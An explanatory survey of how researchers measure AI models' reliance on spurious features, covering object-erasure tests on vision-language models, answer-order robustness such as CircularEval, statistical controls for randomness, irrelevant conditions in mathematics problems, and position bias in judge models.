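Vision-language models answer questions about pictures, and a scene can mislead them about what it contains. Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, measured this by erasing an object from a photograph, leaving the things that usually accompany it, and asking whether the object was there. The erasure changes the correct answer from yes to no. This is the reverse of the ImageNet-9 edit, which keeps the object and changes its surroundings.

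A model might say yes because it tends to agree with any question, or because the erasure left a mark. As a control, they asked about an unrelated absent object in the same edited picture:

Reliance = error rate for the erased object − error rate for the unrelated object

Here the error rate is the average probability the model assigns to the wrong answer. Across 30 open models, reliance averaged 27.4 percentage points, or 22.8 points after the researchers removed pictures with visible traces of the object.

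They also tested 21 models on unedited photographs, using sets of questions in which 80% were about an absent object when objects that usually appear with it were present. The average error rate was 7.8% for photographs from COCO, 28.7% for OpenImages and 26.4% for Objects365, three large collections of everyday scenes. These figures include ordinary mistakes, and some of the labels may be wrong. The researchers removed 835 items from a related benchmark after having another model check those on which nearly all the models disagreed with the label.

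Reliance measured on edited pictures predicted behavior on real ones. Among 18 models, those that relied more on the scene more often reported absent objects in unedited COCO photographs, with a rank correlation of 0.78. But reliance on the scene only weakly predicted reliance on misleading text in the picture, so a model that resists one spurious feature may be vulnerable to another.

Mohammad and Younis used these results to choose models. They multiplied each model's reliance by the estimated share of misleading questions, added its ordinary error rate, and chose the model with the lowest total. On new OpenImages and Objects365 photographs, this gave an error rate of 18.8%, compared with 30.4% when they chose by ordinary error alone. On COCO, where misleading scenes caused few errors, the method brought no clear gain.

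*Seeing without Looking* (2026) replaced the object each question was about with a different one in generated images. The correct answer was then always no, but Qwen3-VL-4B said yes in 27% of cases, Gemma-3-12B in 50%, and LLaVA-1.5-7B, an older model, in 63%. The largest Qwen model tested, with 32 billion parameters, said yes in 35% of cases, more often than the smallest. These rates include any general tendency to say yes, because no control rate was subtracted.

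*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) reports even lower scores on a test covering 124 kinds of spurious correlation. The best of 15 models, some of them commercial, answered only 37.1% of the questions correctly. The researchers built the test from questions that GPT-4o had got wrong, so the result shows that such errors carry over to other models, but not how much accuracy a typical user would lose.

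### Medical images

In medical images, the background can reveal where the image was taken. Singla and colleagues describe a pneumonia detector that had learned to recognize hospital systems, for example from a metal token visible in the X-ray, and that did poorly at new hospitals. A tester could paint out such a token, but many other spurious features overlap with the anatomy and need a more elaborate edit. *RoentMod* (2025) uses a generative model to modify chest X-rays to find and correct such shortcuts.

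Generated edits can reproduce the correlation being tested. In *Leveraging Vision-Language Foundation Models to Reveal Hidden Image-Attribute Relationships in Medical Imaging* (2025), an image model asked to remove an enlarged heart from a chest X-ray also removed the patient's pacemaker, but left other medical devices in place. Enlarged hearts and pacemakers often occur together, but a patient can need a pacemaker for other reasons. If a diagnostic classifier changed its answer on the edited X-ray, the tester couldn't tell whether it had responded to the heart or to the missing pacemaker.

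## Measuring reliance in language models

The order of the options in a multiple-choice question shouldn't affect which one is right. It is one of the easiest features to vary when testing a language model, because the options can be reordered without rewriting anything. Several tests that vary the order compute robust accuracy under another name.

Liu, Duan and colleagues (2023) introduced CircularEval in *MMBench*, a set of more than 3,000 multiple-choice questions about pictures. The model sees a question with n options n times. Between attempts, the options move up one place and the first goes to the end, so every option appears once under each letter. The model gets credit only if it picks the right option all n times. In one example, the model has to count the four apples in a picture. It answers correctly when "4" is option A, B or D, but when "4" is option C, it picks B, which stands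 for 1, so it fails the question.

The core features z are the picture, the question and the options, and the spurious feature s is the order of the options. The label is the content of the right option, not its letter. The set S contains the n rotations of the options, and the CircularEval score is the robust accuracy over S, which is the share of questions that the model gets right under every rotation.

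The order of the answer options, like the wording of a question, need not correlate with the answer in the training data. But a model's preference for one letter works like a shortcut, because it produces right answers whenever the correct option has that letter. Liu and colleagues observed such preferences in several models.

These are some of their results, in percent. The first column of figures is calculated from the other two:

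| Model | Right in one order | Right in every rotation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4v | 85.1 | 74.3 | 10.8 |
| InternLM-XComposer2 | 83.8 | 79.1 | 4.7 |
| Gemini-Pro-V | 82.6 | 70.9 | 11.7 |
| LLaVA-v1.5-13B | 75.8 | 67.2 | 8.6 |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | 73.7 | 62.5 | 11.2 |
| OpenFlamingo v2 | 36.7 | 2.6 | 34.1 |

Requiring a model to answer each question correctly in every rotation changes the ranking. GPT-4v scores 1.3 points above InternLM-XComposer2 when each question appears once, but 4.8 points below it under the stricter rule. OpenFlamingo v2 loses more than nine-tenths of its correct answers under that rule.

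Refusals may account for a little of GPT-4v's gap. It refused to answer in 1.8% of runs, mostly on questions that required naming a celebrity, and a single refusal is enough to fail a question. Questions it refused in every rotation don't add to the gap, because they were also marked wrong in the original order.

### Ten orders for each question

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Scores, Unstable Answers*, tested models that answer questions about videos. Each question appeared in ten orders, the original and nine random ones. For two Qwen models with 1,500 questions each, accuracy averaged 55.99% per order, but the models were right in all ten orders on only 34.0% of the questions. (Zhu and colleagues compare this to CircularEval, though their orders are random and not rotations.)

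The gap is 22.0 points and the relative gap is 39.2%, so about two in five answers that were right in one order were wrong in at least one other order.

The two models changed their answer on 53.0% of the questions. On another 13%, they gave the same wrong answer in all ten orders. These 13% lower robust accuracy, but they are not evidence that the models rely on the order.

The usual scores don't show any of this. Across three models and three sets of questions, reordering the options changed the answer to between 40.8% and 66.4% of the questions, while accuracy never varied by more than 5.8 points between orders. Even that variation was enough for one order in ten to reverse the ranking of two models on two of the three sets.

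The order seems to matter most when a model has little other information. When Zhu and colleagues removed the video, Qwen3-VL's accuracy fell from 57.7% to 38.5%, and its flip rate rose from 50.3% to 79.9%. With the video, answers were least stable when the model's first and second choices were close in probability. In the fifth of questions with the smallest difference, 89.6% of answers changed with the order, compared with 48.5% of the rest.

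### Separating reliance from chance

Language models often choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers on two runs. A rule that requires k right answers then lowers the score even if the order has no effect. If each answer is independently right with probability p, the model passes a question with probability p^k:

| Chance that one answer is right | 2 versions | 4 versions | 10 versions |
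|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 98% | 96% | 90% |
| 90% | 81% | 66% | 35% |
| 50% | 25% | 6% | 0.1% |

A model that has a 90% chance of answering each question correctly, whatever the order, would still have a gap of 24 points with four orders and 55 points with ten.

We can't correct for this using average accuracy alone, because the size of the false gap depends on how the errors are spread across questions. Suppose a model is always right on half the questions and right 80% of the time on the other half. Its average is again 90%, but it passes 70% of the questions when each has four versions and 55% when each has ten. If it is always right on 90% of the questions and always wrong on the rest, it passes 90% however many versions there are.

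The remedy is to repeat the same input as many times as the test varies it. For each question, the tester picks one of the k orders at random and runs it k times, then runs each of the k orders once:

Part of the gap due to order = share right in all k runs of one order − share right in all k orders

Let p₁, …, p_k be the model's chances of answering a question correctly in k different orders. If it answers k times in the same order, its chance of being right every time, averaged over the orders, is (p₁^k + … + p_k^k)/k. If it answers once in each order, the chance is p₁p₂…p_k. The first is never smaller than the second, because an arithmetic mean is never smaller than the corresponding geometric mean, and they are equal only if the order doesn't affect the model's chances. For example, a model that is certain to be right in two orders and has an 80% chance in two others passes 70.5% of the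 time with repeats and 64% with different orders, so the order accounts for 6.5 points. Subtracting 64% from the average accuracy of 90% would instead give a gap of 26 points.

Zhu and colleagues avoided most of the randomness by having the models always take the most probable next word. Their data also allow a check, because a question with three options has only six possible orders, so some of its ten versions were identical. In all 2,952 repeats, the model gave the same answer as before. Randomness within a run therefore can't explain the 22-point gap.

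Separate runs can still differ, because graphics chips don't always perform the same calculation in the same way, and a tiny numerical difference can change a close decision. Zhu and colleagues measured this "re-run floor" by repeating a whole run without changing anything. The consensus answer, which is the one a model gives most often over the ten orders, changed on 2.34% of questions for Qwen3-VL, on 3.67% for Qwen2.5-VL and on none for InternVL2.5. The answer from a single order may well be less stable.

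They compared this floor with the results of a second experiment, in which they changed the frames that the model saw. A model usually receives only a few frames of a video, such as eight at equal intervals, and the first can come from the start or slightly later. Shifting all eight frames changed the consensus answer on 18.7% of questions for Qwen3-VL and 20.1% for Qwen2.5-VL, or 8.0 and 5.5 times the floor. Unlike reordering the options, shifting the frames changes the evidence. Some of the changed answers may therefore be reasonable, since a decisive moment can fall between two frames.

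Repeating an identical run can also be too weak a control, because the consensus depends on which ten orders the tester uses, and a re-run keeps those the same. Zhu and colleagues therefore split the ten orders at random into two sets of five. The consensus answers of the two sets disagreed on 18.5% to 19.4% of questions with the same frames, depending on the model, and on 25.1% to 27.9% with shifted frames. By this comparison, the shift added only about 6 to 9 percentage points.

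The tester should compare the two conditions question by question to decide whether an effect exceeds the floor. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions three times, twice in the same order and once in a new one. On 30 questions the answer changes only on the repeat, and on 120 it changes only in the new order. McNemar's test, which Zhu and colleagues apply to changes in answers, uses only these 150 questions. If the order had no effect, each question would be equally likely to fall in either group, and a split as uneven as 120 to 30 would practically never happen.

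### How many orders to try

A four-option question has 24 possible orders and a five-option question has 120, so CircularEval tries only a small fraction of them. Every option still appears in every position, which is enough to expose a fixed preference for one letter. But rotation keeps most options next to the same neighbors, so it may miss effects that depend on which options are side by side.

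Trying only some of the orders overstates robust accuracy, and the flip rates of Zhu and colleagues show how much a small number can miss:

| Orders tried | Share of questions whose answer changed |
|---|---|
| 2 | 25.3% |
| 3 | 36.4% |
| 4 | 42.4% |
| 6 | 48.8% |
| 8 | 52.0% |
| 10 | 54.0% |

A common shortcut is to compare the original order with its reverse. On the 1,298 questions where this was possible, the answer changed 32.2% of the time, compared with 58.3% with all ten orders. The increase slows as orders are added, but ten may not be enough for questions with four or five options, so the 34.0% figure is probably somewhat too high as well.

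The score from guessing also depends on the number of options. A model that makes a new random guess each time passes a question with n options with probability (1/n)^n, which is 25% for two options, 3.7% for three, 0.4% for four and 0.03% for five. A model that always answers "A" scores zero. But a model that guesses once and then keeps choosing that option, wherever it appears, passes with probability 1/n. A score above (1/n)^n is therefore evidence of consistency, but not necessarily of knowledge.

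*Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) rotates the options but averages the results instead of requiring every answer to be right, because chance accuracy shrinks so quickly under that requirement. With averaging, chance accuracy is always 1/n, and a preference for one letter can't raise the score. But the average doesn't show how many answers depend on the order. With four options, a model that is right in two rotations of every question scores 50%, and so does a model that is right in every rotation of half the questions and in none of the rest. The average and the all-correct score come from the same runs, so a tester can report both.

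### Which questions benefit from their position

If a model prefers option A, questions whose right answer is at A form the aligned group, and the rest form the conflicting group. A tester can measure each position's advantage by moving the right answer to each position in turn and calculating the share of questions the model gets right, called its recall for that position. The standard deviation of these shares is zero if no position has an advantage.

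This measure and the flip rate can differ completely. Suppose two models each answer the same four questions with the right option in every position:

| Question | First model is right when the answer is at | Second model is right when the answer is at |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A or B |
| 2 | A | B or C |
| 3 | A | C or D |
| 4 | A | D or A |

Both models change their answer to every question when the options are reordered, so both have a flip rate of 100% and a robust accuracy of zero. The first always picks A, so its recall is 100% at A and zero elsewhere, with a standard deviation of 43 points. The second has a recall of 50% at every position and therefore a standard deviation of zero, although which questions it gets right still depends on the order.

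*A, B, C, or Stable?* (Hanna and Feng, 2026) found something close to the second pattern in real models. The study rotated the answer options of 1,140 questions from MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects. A question can count toward robust accuracy only if the model's answer never changes, so robust accuracy is at most 100% minus the flip rate. The last column below uses this limit to give the smallest gap consistent with the study's figures.

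| Model | Accuracy | Flip rate | Standard deviation of recall | Gap is at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.5% | 22.5% | 0.42 points | 7.0 points |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 81.8% | 20.3% | 2.02 points | 2.1 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.3% | 31.2% | 2.29 points | 5.5 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.1% | 54.7% | 5.56 points | 13.9 points |

Claude Haiku 4.5 was almost equally accurate at every position, yet it changed its answer to more than a fifth of the questions. Testing only for a preferred letter would have revealed almost nothing wrong. All four models are small, so the flip rates may not apply to the strongest models of 2026.

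Instructing Llama-3.1-8B to reason before answering nearly removed its positional advantage. The standard deviation of its recall fell from 5.56 to 0.81 points, but its flip rate barely moved, from 54.74% to 53.25%. Its accuracy rose to 65.6%. Since its robust accuracy was still at most 46.8%, the gap was at least 18.9 points. (Both figures for the gap are minimums, so the true gap may not have grown.)

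Some of these changes may be due to chance. Hanna and Feng set the models to give their most probable answers, but they used models hosted by outside companies, which don't guarantee identical results, and they did not repeat the rotation runs. Reasoning may also make a model's answers less repeatable, because a long text has more points at which a small numerical difference can change the rest of the text. Reasoning could have reduced Llama's reliance on the order while adding randomness, and the flip rate alone can't distinguish this from reasoning having no effect.

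A preference for certain letters did not cause most of the video models' instability either. Across the ten orders, a model chose its most frequent content 81% of the time on average, but its most frequent letter only 46% of the time. When Zhu and colleagues removed the letters and had a model write out its choice from an unlabeled list, its flip rate fell only from 53.0% to 49.0% in a test on 100 questions. Correcting the models' scores for their letter preferences raised accuracy by 0.2 points.

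Measuring recall by position requires moving the right answer between positions. If each question appears in only one order, the positions contain different questions, and one position may have harder ones. Hanna and Feng show this with a method that scores each option without displaying the others, so position cannot affect the score. GPT-4.1 mini still seemed weaker at position D, with an accuracy of 77.4%, compared with 83.5% to 86.6% at the other positions. The cause was options like "all of the above", which make no sense in isolation. They were the right answer to 41 questions, and in 37 of those they were at D. Without the 41 questions, accuracy at D was 82.6%.

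The same options are a problem for rotation, because "all of the above" refers to nothing if it moves to the top of the list. A tester should leave out the 78 of the 1,140 questions that have such options, or keep those options in place.

### Answers that ignore the order

An evaluator can make the order of the options irrelevant by hiding them from the model. In one of Hanna and Feng's methods, the model answers in its own words, and a program then picks the option most similar to that answer. The flip rate is zero by design, so robust accuracy equals standard accuracy, but both are low on MMLU, at 46.7% for GPT-4.1 mini, 44.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 40.7% for Qwen2.5-7B.

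All three models do better when they see the options, even on robust accuracy. The gap between accuracy and robust accuracy can't exceed the flip rate, so GPT-4.1 mini's robust accuracy with visible options is at least about 81.8 − 20.3 = 61.5%. The minimum is about 62% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 43% for Qwen2.5-7B. A method that is completely unaffected by option order can therefore still be the wrong choice for someone who cares only about accuracy under the worst order.

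The scores are probably low because the program often fails to match a free answer to the right option. When a language model did the matching, GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy was 81.6%, almost the same as with direct answers, and its flip rate was 12.6% instead of 20.3%. The matching step shows the options in some order, so a little of the reliance on order returns. According to Hanna and Feng, earlier researchers made a model ignore the order by changing how it processes positions in the text, with almost no effect on accuracy.

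Training a model to be consistent across option orders can make it less consistent. Zhu and colleagues penalized Qwen2.5-VL during training for giving the options different probabilities in different orders. With the strongest penalty, the flip rate rose from 53.3% to 80.0% in a test on 150 questions. A model can reduce such a penalty by spreading probability more evenly across the options. This shrinks the differences between orders, but it also shrinks the top choice's lead, so a smaller change in probability is enough to overturn it.

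### Irrelevant conditions in mathematics problems

Other tests add a statement that is irrelevant to the answer. Textbook problems rarely include numbers that the solver doesn't need, so a model trained on them could learn the shortcut of using every number in the text.

Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Correlation or Causation*, tested for this with Math500-Noop. They had a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, add one or two irrelevant numerical conditions to each problem in Math500, a standard set of 500 mathematics problems. One problem defines f(x) = (3x − 2)/(x − 2) and asks for f(−2) + f(−1) + f(0). The altered version adds "and given that a = 7 and b = −5". Neither letter occurs in the rest of the problem, so the answer is 14/3 in both versions. (If the problem had already used the letter a, the same addition could have changed the answer.)

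They measure reliance as the drop in accuracy from the original version to the altered one, divided by accuracy on the original. This can be smaller than the relative gap, because accuracy on the altered version includes problems that the model solves only in that version.

Training a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, by reinforcement learning for 2,000 steps reduced the drop from 39% of the original accuracy to about 17%. In this training, the model tries to solve problems, and the attempts that reach the right answer are reinforced.

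The usual alternative to reinforcement learning is distillation, in which a model learns to imitate a stronger model's solutions. Fu and colleagues trained one base model both ways on the same data. The distilled version was more accurate on Math500, but the version trained by reinforcement learning was more accurate on Math500-Noop. A developer who looked only at standard accuracy would have chosen the model that irrelevant numbers mislead more often.

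Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SWEET*, extended the test to five sets of mathematics problems and five open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Irrelevant conditions lowered average accuracy from 65.2% to 53.7%. For the largest model, the relative drop was greatest on the hardest problems:

| Problems | Original | With irrelevant conditions | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
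| Math500 | 85.8% | 79.8% | 7% |
| GSM-Symbolic | 87.5% | 80.1% | 8% |
| AMC | 77.2% | 67.7% | 12% |
| Gaokao-Math | 71.9% | 62.3% | 13% |
| AIME | 54.4% | 42.2% | 22% |

The AIME percentages are consistent with a set of 90 problems, so the difference would be only 11 problems. An 8-billion-parameter model did not show this pattern. It lost between 19% and 25% of its accuracy on every set, and its smallest loss was on AIME.

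SWEET is also a method for reducing this reliance. It starts with up to 20 problems that a model solves in the original version but fails in the altered one, the kind that make up the gap. It compares the model's internal activity on the two versions and finds two patterns associated with failure. One appears where the model takes up the irrelevant condition. The other extends over the whole solution, and the researchers connect it with overthinking, in which a model keeps doubting and revising sound steps. SWEET then edits the model's weights so that selected components no longer contribute to these patterns.

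The researchers compared it with methods that only shorten the reasoning. These are averages over all the models and problem sets:

| Method | Original | With irrelevant conditions | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 65.2% | 53.7% | 17.6% |
| Chain-of-Draft | 52.2% | 51.0% | 2.4% |
| SEAL | 67.8% | 62.7% | 7.6% |
| SWEET | 67.2% | 65.5% | 2.5% |

Chain-of-Draft, which keeps each reasoning step very short, has the smallest drop, but it is less accurate than the unedited model on both versions. SWEET's drop is almost as small, and it is 14.5 points more accurate on the altered problems. The researchers designed the edits for irrelevant conditions in mathematics problems and did not test whether they help with other spurious features.

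### Judge models that see two answers

Researchers often use one language model to judge which of two texts is better. The order of the texts is a feature with two values, and the tester can try both. When the better text is known, the judge's robust accuracy is the share of pairs it judges correctly in both orders. A judge that always prefers the first text is right half the time when the order is random, but its robust accuracy is zero. A judge that guesses at random each time has an accuracy of 50% and a robust accuracy of 25%.

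When nobody knows the right verdict, the same rule measures only consistency. Fu and colleagues used it this way to check how SWEET works. They had GPT-6-Luna, a language model, judge whether the unedited or the edited model's solution made more use of the irrelevant condition. The edited model won a comparison only if it came out better in both orders, and lost only if it came out worse in both.

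The model edited to target irrelevant conditions won 51.6% of the comparisons and lost 4.4%. The model edited to target overthinking won 26.4% and lost 20.2%. A judge that picked one of the two texts at random each time would produce 25% wins and 25% losses, so the first result is far from chance, but the second is weak evidence of improvement.

A judge that chooses the same solution in both orders could still be relying on another feature, such as length. The first edit also made solutions to the altered problems 20% shorter, so a judge biased toward short texts would choose the edited solution wherever it appeared. The researchers therefore added a check without a judge, counting the solutions that repeat three consecutive words from the irrelevant condition. The first edit reduced the share of such solutions by 77.5%, and the second by 0.6%.
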